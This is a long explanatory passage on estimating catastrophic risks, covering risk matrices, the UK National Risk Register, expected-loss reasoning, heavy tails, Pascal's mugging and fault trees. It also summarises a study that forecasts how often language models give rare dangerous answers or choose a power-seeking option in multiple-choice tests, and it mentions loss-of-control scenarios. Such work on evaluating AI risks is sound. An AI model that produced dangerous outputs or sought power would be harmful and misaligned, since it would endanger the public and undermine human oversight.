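The probability falls by a factor of 10,000 from top to bottom, but the risk level drops by only two. An assessor who is wrong about one step by a factor of ten will therefore be off by at most one level. But someone who sees only the level can't tell 5 million expected deaths from 500,000.

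The scale has a gap lower down, between LL-1, which ends at one in 100 million, and LL-0, which begins at one in a trillion. A one-in-a-billion chance therefore has no band. Rounding it up to LL-1 gives the pandemic level 6, while rounding it down to LL-0 gives it level 0. For a harm this severe, that choice changes the level more than all the other steps on the scale combined.

The table also misranks some risks whose probabilities are not especially low. A 20% chance of 1,000 deaths gets level 7, while a 1-in-2,000 chance of 400 million deaths gets level 6, although the second risk has 1,000 times as many expected deaths (200,000 versus 200). A regulator's preference for giving severity extra weight can't justify this ranking, because the more severe risk gets the lower level.

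### What the assessors write down

Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to record, for every scenario, the steps in the chain, the assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, any likely biases, and how much the estimate would change if a critical assumption failed. Assessors would also record the version of the AI system, the period covered and the safeguards they assume are in place. If the 2% chance of misuse in the pandemic example depends on the developer screening its users, a reviewer can find that assumption and work out how the estimate would change without it.

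Decision-makers receive only a summary, which gives the highest risk level found for each group of system features and the highest level overall. Team members make independent estimates, compare their reasons where they differ widely, and then report the highest estimate that remains. This guards against underestimation, but bigger teams will tend to report higher levels, since the highest of ten estimates usually exceeds the highest of three.

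The team relies on the width of the bands instead of asking assessors how uncertain they are. That is reasonable if their uncertainty is about tenfold, but a single band hides most of the uncertainty if it is a thousandfold. The workbook was still an early version in its first user tests when the 2025 paper came out, and the gap in the scale and the misplaced examples would be easy to fix. Adding an error bar for each scenario would be a bigger change but probably more useful.

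### Britain's National Risk Register

Governments face the same problem with a longer and more varied list of risks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of its internal National Security Risk Assessment. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, from snow to attacks on satellites.

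The register's matrix is partly logarithmic. It uses the fivefold likelihood bands borrowed for the Cambridge trials, the lowest of which ends at 0.2%. Its five impact levels range from minor to catastrophic and cover seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services. The most severe consequences determine the impact level.

The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because the UK government considers that these threats change faster. This makes it hard to compare the two kinds of risk by row. An accident with a 0.08% chance each year has a 0.4% chance over five years and goes in the second row from the bottom, while a malicious act with the same annual chance has a 0.16% chance over two years and goes in the bottom row. An AI system that caused damage nobody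 had intended would not fit neatly into either category.

Each risk appears on the guide's matrix as a number in a single cell. According to the guide, experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the assessments, but its account of the method includes no confidence rating. The estimates for a well-studied flood and an unprecedented event can therefore look equally certain.

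Each entry describes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst plausible version of a risk once assessors have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Assessors use this standard because nobody could compare two risks if one department described its best case and another its worst, according to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The guidance also requires each scenario to be based on suitable background information, such as intelligence, data or historical precedent.

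The UK government's *Risk assessments* page for the 2023 edition defines the likelihood on the matrix as the chance that the scenario being assessed will happen at least once in the period. The calculation leaves out anything worse. Suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of killing 300,000 people in Britain and a 0.1% chance of killing 30 million. Each contributes 30,000 expected deaths, so planners who exclude the second as an extreme will record only half of the expected loss. That may be a sensible simplification when deciding how many masks to stockpile, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the extreme case deserves separate attention.

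### Could the register tell a disaster from an extinction?

The top impact level already covers a wide range. The 2026 edition uses it for a national power outage, a loss of drinking water and a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. Extinction would have to be placed at the same level.

Suppose an accident that rates as catastrophic has a 0.1% chance of killing 5,000 people in Britain, and another event has a 0.1% chance of killing all of its roughly 70 million inhabitants. Both belong in the cell for the lowest likelihood and highest impact, although the accident has 5 expected deaths and the other event has 70,000. If the accident's chance rises to 0.5%, it moves up a row and outranks the other event, even though its expected deaths rise only to 25.

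The rule about worst cases would probably keep extinction off the matrix anyway, because an assessor would have to argue, with no precedent to cite, that extinction was plausible and not a highly unlikely extreme.

AI is not on the guide's list of the most significant risks. The UK government classes AI's "evolving impact" as a *chronic risk*, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses such risks separately by a different method. Departments must also show how chronic risks could worsen sudden emergencies. The guide's example is that AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out.

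The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also has a separate AI risk register. It includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, according to a ministerial answer under the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* heading. Gradual effects on jobs or public debate suit the chronic category. But an AI-designed pathogen or a sudden loss of control would be an emergency, and readers can't compare either with a flood or a power cut on the published matrix.

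### What the pandemic showed about the estimates

A House of Lords select committee criticised the whole system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The UK Parliament's summary of the findings, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, describes risk management as deficient and inflexible, and the assessment process as centralised and opaque. The committee wanted the government to prepare better for dangers that the country had never experienced.

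In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers agreed with the spirit of the report. In the 2023 *National Risk Register*, the government promised more openness and described the register as a product of lessons from COVID-19. It has since introduced a separate analysis of chronic risks, the first of its kind in Britain. The top impact level still has no upper limit, and the matrix still shows one worst case for each risk.

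The committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, said in a House of Lords debate (2023) that officials had ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks but expected it to be influenza. They had estimated that a coronavirus pandemic would kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, he said, about 211,000 people had died.

Tenfold bands would not have prevented this mistake, though they do show its size. On the agency's redrawn scale, 100 deaths belong in column 3 and 211,000 in column 6, so the estimate was three columns too low, whichever row was chosen. An assessor who added the band numbers would have got a sum three points too small, and nothing in the matrix would have revealed the error.

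The 2026 edition addresses that mistake by including a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, "disease X", rather than relying on a guess about which virus will come next. The UK government rates the pandemic's impact as catastrophic and puts its likelihood at 5–25% over five years.

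## Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms

An assessor who already has a probability and a death toll can avoid range compression by multiplying them instead of using the matrix. Risk B, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a billion people, has 500,000 expected deaths, while risk C, with a 30% chance of killing 20, has 6. The national agency can then see how far apart the two risks are as well as which is larger.

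### What the product preserves

Ranking by expected loss also removes the incentive to split a risk into several entries. The ten causes that each scored only 5 on the agency's first matrix together account for five million expected deaths, almost exactly the same as when the agency lists them as one risk.

People usually justify averages by repetition. An insurer that covers a thousand bakeries can plan around the average fire, but there is only one Earth, so averaging over catastrophes needs a different justification. One such justification considers a person picked at random from everyone alive. That person's chance of being killed by a risk is the expected number of deaths divided by eight billion, which is 1 in 16,000 for B and about 1 in 1.3 billion for C. Someone who wants to protect everyone equally therefore has a reason to rank risks by expected deaths, even for an event that can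 happen only once.

This defence counts only the eight billion deaths that extinction would cause. Many people think extinction would be much worse than that, because it would also prevent all later generations. If humanity could otherwise last another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, extinction would prevent 10^17 future lives, more than ten million times the number of people now alive. Whether to count those lives is a moral question, and the answer can change the expected loss more than any new evidence about probability.

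### How unlikely a disaster must be before we can ignore it

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) bases a safety rule on multiplying probability by harm. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the harms AI causes today.

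Price argues that the heavier burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the concern that AI could cause extinction, though he takes no side on whether it will cause a disaster. Criminal courts place the burden on the prosecution because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Similarly, dismissing a real extinction risk would be far worse than investigating an unreal one. Those who dismiss the concern also need to allow for the chance that they are mistaken.

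Price takes his figures from engineering. NASA's managers aimed to keep the chance of losing a space shuttle to 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* exploded in 1986 with seven people on board, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Price wants a stricter standard for AI, based on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

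The bound is much more lenient than one set by multiplying probability by deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance of seven deaths is 0.00007 expected deaths. An event that kills eight billion people would need a probability of about 1 in 114 trillion to match that. Price's 1 in 10 million allows 800 expected deaths. Nobody could show that a new technology meets the stricter figure, so a rule that required it would effectively ban new technology.

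The aviation figure also applies to a single flight, and Price doesn't specify the equivalent for AI. If it is one model release, and developers release a hundred dangerous models a year, the yearly risk of extinction could be 1 in 100,000 and still be within his bound.

Price's rule works better for deciding what to investigate than for deciding what to forbid, because a study costs little and a ban may cost a great deal. When engineers told one NASA official to delay the *Challenger* launch, he asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Price concedes that such complaints have a reasonable point, since anyone could block almost any project by imagining a large enough disaster. But he replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

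### When the probability is uncertain by a factor of a thousand

A product is only as precise as the numbers that go into it. If B's probability could be anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 200,000, B still ranks above C. But suppose the agency adds a fourth risk, D, with a well-established 2% chance of a million deaths, or 20,000 expected deaths.

| B's probability | B's expected deaths | Larger risk |
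|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 5 million | B |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500,000 | B |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 | B |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 | D |

B and D swap ranks when B's probability crosses 1 in 50,000. Publishing this crossover point would help the agency, because its experts may agree that B is more likely than 1 in 50,000 even if they can't agree on an exact probability. If they can't agree on that either, the order of B and D is unknown, and multiplying more carefully won't settle it.

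The agency could also average the four probabilities. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 720, which gives 1.4 million expected deaths, and the 1 in 200 guess accounts for 90% of that total. If the agency cuts the weight on that guess from 25% to 5% and shares the rest equally among the other three, the total falls to about 430,000. An average like this mostly reflects how seriously the agency takes the most pessimistic guess, even though it looks like a compromise between several views. This makes the average unreliable if that guess is hard to justify, as guesses about rare events often are.

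### When the largest events make up most of the average

So far, each risk has had a single death toll. But a pandemic or a cyber attack could be any size, so the agency needs an average over the possible death tolls. That average is easy to estimate when most events are of similar size, but much harder when the distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events contribute much or most of the expected loss.

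The standard example is the Pareto distribution. Suppose that an event of some kind kills at least m people. The chance that it kills more than x people is

P(deaths > x) = (m/x)^a

The exponent a determines how quickly larger events become rarer. If a is 2, events that kill at least ten times as many people are a hundred times rarer. If a is 1, they are ten times rarer, and if a is 0.5, they are only about three times rarer. The average number of deaths is am/(a − 1) when a is above 1. When a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because each tenfold range of death tolls adds at least as much to it as the range below and the distribution has no upper limit.

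Real death tolls do end, because only about eight billion people are alive. Cutting the distribution off there and rescaling the remaining probabilities makes every average finite. With m set at 1,000 deaths, the results are:

| Exponent a | Average deaths, no upper limit | Average deaths, limit of 8 billion | Share of the limited average from events that kill over a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.0001% |
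| 1.5 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.06% |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 8,800 | 6% |
| 1 | Infinite | 15,900 | 13% |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 2.8 million | 65% |

With an exponent of 0.5, half of all events kill fewer than about 4,000 people, and 98% kill fewer than the average. Only about one event in 1,500 kills more than a billion people, but these events account for most of the average death toll. There is a 94% chance that a record of 100 past events would include none this large.

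At this exponent, the average equals the square root of the product of the minimum and maximum, so it also depends heavily on the maximum. If an assessor counts 10^17 future lives and raises the maximum to match, the average rises from 2.8 million to 10 billion. With an exponent of 2, the same change makes almost no difference.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo's *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) reports that pandemics belong at the dangerous end of this table. An earlier analysis by Taleb and Cirillo put the exponent for pandemic deaths below 1. One reason is that infections multiply, so a small difference in growth becomes a large difference in the total. After 100 days, an outbreak growing by 10% a day is about 14,000 times its original size, while one growing by 12% a day is about 84,000 times. If growth rates follow an exponential distribution, the totals follow a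 Pareto distribution. The same would hold for other harms that spread by copying, such as self-replicating malicious software.

More data helps less than one would expect. Taleb and colleagues say that estimating the average of a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.13 takes 10^14 observations to be as reliable as 30 observations from a normal, bell-shaped distribution. They treat anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. Cirillo repeats this advice in his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, but that is hardly independent support. Taleb and colleagues also claim that the average doesn't exist at exponents of 1 or below, which is strictly true only if harm has no upper limit. If there is a limit, the average exists, but we still can't estimate it from a realistic number of observations.

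Nobody has even a short series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate an exponent. An assessor who gives an average death toll has in effect assumed an exponent, and the table shows how much the average depends on that assumption.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails could undermine the cost-benefit analysis of climate change. His result, known as the *dismal theorem*, combines two assumptions. The first comes from standard economic models, which assume that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In many of these models, its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. The second is that we know too little about extreme warming for the probabilities of the worst outcomes to shrink quickly.

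Suppose each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar a hundred times more valuable but is only ten times less likely than the fall before it. The successive falls then contribute 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on to the expected value of an extra dollar in the future, and the sum has no limit. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything to make the worst futures slightly less poor. Weitzman did not recommend that. He accepted that a limit on how bad things could get would make the sum finite, but the recommended sacrifice would then depend largely on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

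William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is heavy enough and the value of a dollar rises steeply enough as consumption falls. He also objected that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should be willing to pay any amount to avoid the smallest chance of it, but their behaviour shows that they aren't.

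Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but he does less to show that analysts can estimate the finite figure that replaces it. The table's average of 2.8 million deaths is also finite, yet changing the limit can still change that average by a factor of thousands.

### Whether good forecasters can estimate a heavy tail

Taleb and colleagues also use heavy tails to criticise the forecasting tournaments associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. These tournaments identified *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants typically estimate the chance that an event will happen by a given date, and the organisers score them once the answer is known. Taleb and colleagues call it a "masquerade" to use such scores for extreme risks, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while the harm can be almost any size.

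The Pareto distribution above illustrates their objection. Suppose that forecasters correctly give a 10% chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The expected deaths are 200 if the exponent is 2, but about 283,000 if it is 0.5. So even when the forecasters' probability is correct, the expected loss is still uncertain by a factor of about 1,400.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that their programme never set out to measure tails in this way. They also deny that anyone has to choose between estimating yes-or-no probabilities and studying extremes, since the probabilities carry some information about the tail. For instance, forecasters could estimate the chances of more than 1,000 deaths and of more than ten million. If they say 10% and 0.1%, a Pareto curve through both points has an exponent of about 0.5.

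This partly answers the objection, but the result is sensitive to errors in the probability. If the 0.1% should have been 0.03%, the exponent is about 0.63 and the expected deaths fall from 283,000 to about 60,000. A tournament would need thousands of resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right about such probabilities from one who is off by a factor of three.

Taleb and colleagues would rather study the extremes directly. They point to the Netherlands, which builds its dykes for extreme sea levels, including some higher than any on record. Engineers estimate those levels from the shape of the tail of the distribution. Where a harm can multiply through a whole system, Taleb and colleagues would also demand evidence of safety instead of waiting for evidence of danger. Dutch engineers can extrapolate from records of past high water, but there are no such records for an AI catastrophe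 and no scored forecasts of comparable events, so both camps have to rely on judgement.

### Pascal's mugger and the devil's tickets

If only people now alive count, tiny probabilities can't dominate a ranking. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone means 0.008 expected deaths. But if extinction would also prevent 10^17 future lives, the same chance means an expected loss of 100,000 lives, and if even more future lives were at stake, it could outrank any ordinary danger.

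The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this problem in 2009 with a story he called *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a huge reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. The mugger asks what probability he gives it, and raises the reward until the expected gain exceeds the contents of the wallet. If Pascal gives the promise one chance in a quadrillion, the reward has to be worth more than a quadrillion wallets. Pascal has no grounds to refuse as long as he follows expected value and accepts that rewards can be arbitrarily large.

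Expected value can be hard to accept when probabilities are small, but so are the alternatives, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

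There are three ways to respond. A *reckless* theory implies that every trade is worth making, and so ranks a practically worthless ticket above a guaranteed year of life. A *timid* theory rules out at least one trade, so at some point no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. A *non-transitive* theory ranks each ticket above the one before but does not rank the last above the first.

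Beckstead and Thomas note that the same problem arises for harms. Most people would say that a 99.9% chance of 10,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 certain deaths, and that a 99.8% chance of 100,000 deaths is worse still. If these steps can continue forever, a tiny chance of an enormous death toll ends up worse than 1,000 certain deaths. With only eight billion people at risk, the steps have to stop after the sixth, at a 99.4% chance of a billion deaths. There is no paradox in that case, because that prospect is worse than 1,000 certain deaths.

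### What each way out gives up

Always choosing the option with the highest expected value means accepting recklessness, which many philosophers call *fanaticism*. *Summary*, Harris's short account of a paper by Hayden Wilkinson, illustrates the view with a donor who has £1,500. The money could buy mosquito nets and probably save a life, or it could fund research into simulated minds that might live indefinitely. The research project is probably physically impossible, but it is assumed to have the higher expected value, so a fanatic would fund it.

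*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends this verdict by arguing that people who reject it face worse problems. They have to turn down trades that look clearly attractive, and their rankings can depend on events their choices cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. They also have to either treat lotteries with the same structure differently or let minute differences in probability decide the ranking.

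Fanaticism causes its own problems when rewards are unlimited. Suppose a game saves two lives with a probability of one half, four with a probability of one quarter, eight with a probability of one eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number saved, so the expectation is infinite, but any actual play saves a finite number. After seeing the result, a fanatic would always give it up for a new play, even if the new play would save slightly fewer lives. They can therefore predict, before they start, that they will trade the game for a worse version of itself. Beckstead and Thomas find that reckless theories in general conflict with plausible principles about when one option is clearly better than another.

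Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested **ignoring very small probabilities** in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019. Ignoring them defeats the mugger's argument, but it requires deciding what counts as one outcome. A pandemic that kills a billion people could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any cut-off, and ignoring all of them would mean ignoring the pandemic.

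Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, which orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. The result then no longer depends on how the outcomes are described, but it still depends on the size of the slice. If the agency ignores the worst 0.1%, it disregards B, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a billion deaths. If it faces three independent risks like B, the chance that at least one occurs is about 0.15%, so the agency ignores 0.1% and counts the remaining 0.05% or so in full.

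The philosopher Petra Kosonen objects that people who discount tiny probabilities this way are vulnerable to money pumps, sequences of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off. According to the summary of her paper on the far future, she accepts that discounting protects against Pascal's mugging but does not think it removes the case for caring about distant generations.

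Discounting small probabilities also doesn't change many real decisions, because the probabilities involved are not small. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and a costly measure would lower it by one part in a trillion. Extinction and survival are both too likely to ignore, so someone who discounts small probabilities but otherwise maximizes expected value has to give this tiny change its full weight. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Christian Tarsney (2026) shows that, under a few weak assumptions, a rule that dismisses all such changes leads to circular preferences. He concludes that a range of attitudes to extreme risks is rational, but that unlimited fanaticism and a blanket refusal to let small probabilities guide decisions are not.

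**Putting a limit on value** still ranks options by expected value but assumes that outcomes can only get so good or so bad. No promise can then be worth more than the limit, so the mugger fails. The drawback is that further losses hardly count near the limit. Suppose the badness of d deaths is 1 − e^(−d/1 billion), an arbitrary curve that levels off towards 1. A billion deaths then score 0.63 and eight billion score almost 1. Anyone who used this curve would choose a 60% chance of human extinction over the certain loss of one billion people.

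A limit on total value can also make the value of helping people depend on what has happened in distant galaxies. If enough good things had already happened there, total value would be close to its maximum, and lifting millions of people out of poverty would hardly increase it. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. They are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can be, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less because there have been many others.

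**Giving up transitivity** is the least useful option for anyone who wants a list of priorities. If extinction ranks above floods, floods above power cuts, and power cuts above extinction, there is no top priority to fund.

### One in a thousand is not astronomically small

These philosophical disputes concern probabilities far below those at which safety engineers already act. The table shows the difference, using Price's engineering figures and, for comparison, the chance that a fair coin lands heads on every toss.

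| Probability | Where it appears | Heads in a row | Expected deaths if everyone alive would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Engineers' estimate for the space shuttle | About 7 | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | A possible figure for an AI catastrophe | 10 | 8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers' target for the shuttle | About 17 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | Serious accidents per commercial flight | About 23 | 800 |
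| 1 in a quadrillion | The mugger's promise | 50 | 0.000008 |
| Under 1 in 10^21 | The devil's last ticket | 70 or more | Practically zero |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everyone is a hundred times the risk that NASA's managers said they would accept for a crew of seven. If airlines applied a cut-off high enough to exclude it, they would also ignore the chance of a crash on any given flight. A limit on value doesn't make the risk negligible either, because on the curve above, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is about as bad as the certain loss of a million people. Someone can therefore reject fanaticism and still rank such a risk near the top of a government's list.

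The size of a risk is separate from how much any one donor or government can reduce it. A single donor might lower a 1 in 1,000 risk by a billionth of its size, and that decision does resemble the philosophers' cases. A government that could halve the same risk faces a much more ordinary choice.

"Low probability, high impact" describes every row of the table, so that description alone isn't enough reason to dismiss a risk as a Pascal's mugging. Anyone who puts an AI catastrophe in the same class as the mugger's promise would have to defend a probability about 100 million times lower than the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. The aviation figure comes from counting accidents over millions of flights, but AI has no comparable record.

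## How near-zero probabilities are calculated, and when the model is wrong

Airlines can estimate the risk of an accident from past accidents. When an event has never happened, the simplest way to estimate its probability is to count how often it could have happened and didn't.

### Counting the times nothing went wrong

Suppose engineers run a system n times without seeing the failure they fear. If every run has the same independent chance of failure, p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. A value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with the record. The borderline value comes from

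(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This *rule of three* gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

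To support a claim that the chance of failure is one in a million, engineers need about three million runs without a failure, and for one in a billion they need three billion. The runs also have to be relevant. Three million harmless conversations with a chatbot are weak evidence that its more capable successor is safe, or that the same chatbot is safe in the hands of people who want to cause harm. Humanity has survived for roughly 300,000 years, so by the same rule the chance of extinction from natural causes is at most about 1 in 100,000 a year. That record doesn't help us estimate the risk from AI, because AI has existed for only a tiny fraction of that time.

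The rule gives only a limit. To get a best estimate, statisticians combine the record with a *prior*, a distribution describing what they believed about p beforehand. Different priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates. After 1,000 clean runs, a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives an average p of about 1 in 1,000, while another common prior gives about 1 in 2,000.

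Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend putting all available information into the prior. They warn that a deliberately cautious estimate can lead to a bad decision. For example, a buyer might have to choose between an old system that fails twice in 1,000 runs and a new one that has completed 1,000 runs without failing. The upper limit on the new system's failure rate is three in 1,000, so a buyer who relies on that limit keeps the old system, although the new one probably fails less often. For an AI catastrophe there are hardly any relevant runs, so the estimate would come almost entirely from the prior.

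### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

A developer may test a chatbot on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

The method relies on a chatbot's ability to answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a refusal 99 times out of 100 and a dangerous answer once has an *elicitation probability* of 1%. A test that runs each query once would probably record a refusal. The elicitation probability can be estimated by running the query many times or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer.

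The team then looks only at the worst queries. The worst of 1,000 is usually more dangerous than the worst of 100, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a pattern. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, each tenfold rise in the number of queries shrinks −log p by roughly the same factor. They fit this pattern to the ten most dangerous queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers. With invented figures, it works like this:

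| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Worst query's elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The test would probably have produced no dangerous answers, but the forecast is sensitive to noise. If the second measurement had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast for a million queries would be about 1 in 70.

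For the main experiment, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the worst ones, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the actual value, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the team's method.

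The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer, because small probabilities add up over hundreds of thousands of attempts. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These results are useful to a developer who would otherwise know only that the test found no failures. But the largest deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and real ones can be millions of times larger. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at that scale but have not checked. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

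The forecast estimates the probability of a harmful output, which is only one step toward a catastrophe. In most of the experiments, the team counted a model as having failed if it was likely to produce one particular sentence or keyword. In others, failure meant choosing the power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question. For such an output to lead to mass deaths, someone must want to use it and have the materials, skill and luck to succeed, and everyone who might have intervened must fail to stop them. The probabilities of these other steps have to come from other sources.

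### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Engineers have two standard diagrams for such chains. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from an initial mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches forwards according to whether each safeguard works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* as the first large-scale use of both.

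These diagrams let engineers calculate the probability of a disaster they have never seen from failures they have seen. Suppose a plant loses its cooling only if two backup generators both fail, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both, the total is about 1 in 900. An engineer who leaves out the flood underestimates the risk by a factor of 11, even with the right figure for each generator.

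Assuming independence is an even bigger problem for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model's abilities tend to improve together, so one that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success. The attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts if the steps are independent, but once in 10 if a single underlying ability decides all five. Most current AI risk models assume independence, partly because the alternative takes a lot of work. Someone would need to estimate the relationship between every pair of quantities, and there are 10 pairs among five quantities and 45 among ten.

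*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares two ways of adapting these methods to AI. In **scenario-based estimation**, developed by Murray and colleagues in 2025, analysts choose representative scenarios, such as one type of criminal attacking one type of target. For each one, they estimate how often someone attempts it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm follows. They start from historical data on cases without AI, then ask experts how far a model's scores on relevant tests should raise each number. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

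A **Bayesian network** instead represents the whole system as a diagram of causes and effects. Each element, such as the attacker's skill or the quality of the defences, has a table with its probability under every combination of the elements that influence it. This allows for dependence between steps, and analysts can update the whole network when new evidence arrives about one part. But an element with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, and for AI catastrophes most of them would be guesses. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

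Scenarios are suited to deciding which step of an attack to block, while a network suits a regulator who wants to know whether a system has crossed a risk limit. Where data are lacking, both depend on *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts.

They also share a more basic problem, which is that a diagram contains only the pathways someone thought of. A nuclear plant has a fixed set of pumps and valves, but a general-purpose AI system can do things its developers never anticipated. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates may therefore be only lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is low enough. The estimates are lower bounds only if the probabilities for the included pathways aren't too high, and nobody can check that against past catastrophes. Analysts could test individual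 steps, for instance with trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers.

Analysts could also build several models and compare them. Jackson and colleagues argue that models with different estimates of the yearly damage may still show the same safeguard to be the most helpful, and that this agreement may matter more for a decision. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models use the same data and experts, because they may then contain the same mistakes.

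### Asking underwriters to price imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find some of the missing pathways. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. An agency, such as an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, would write detailed stories about AI disasters, moving events from the unimagined group into the imagined one. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, would then estimate how often each event would occur and how much it would cost. The agency would add up the results, publish them and write another story.

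The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the US Treasury's programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The exercise specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

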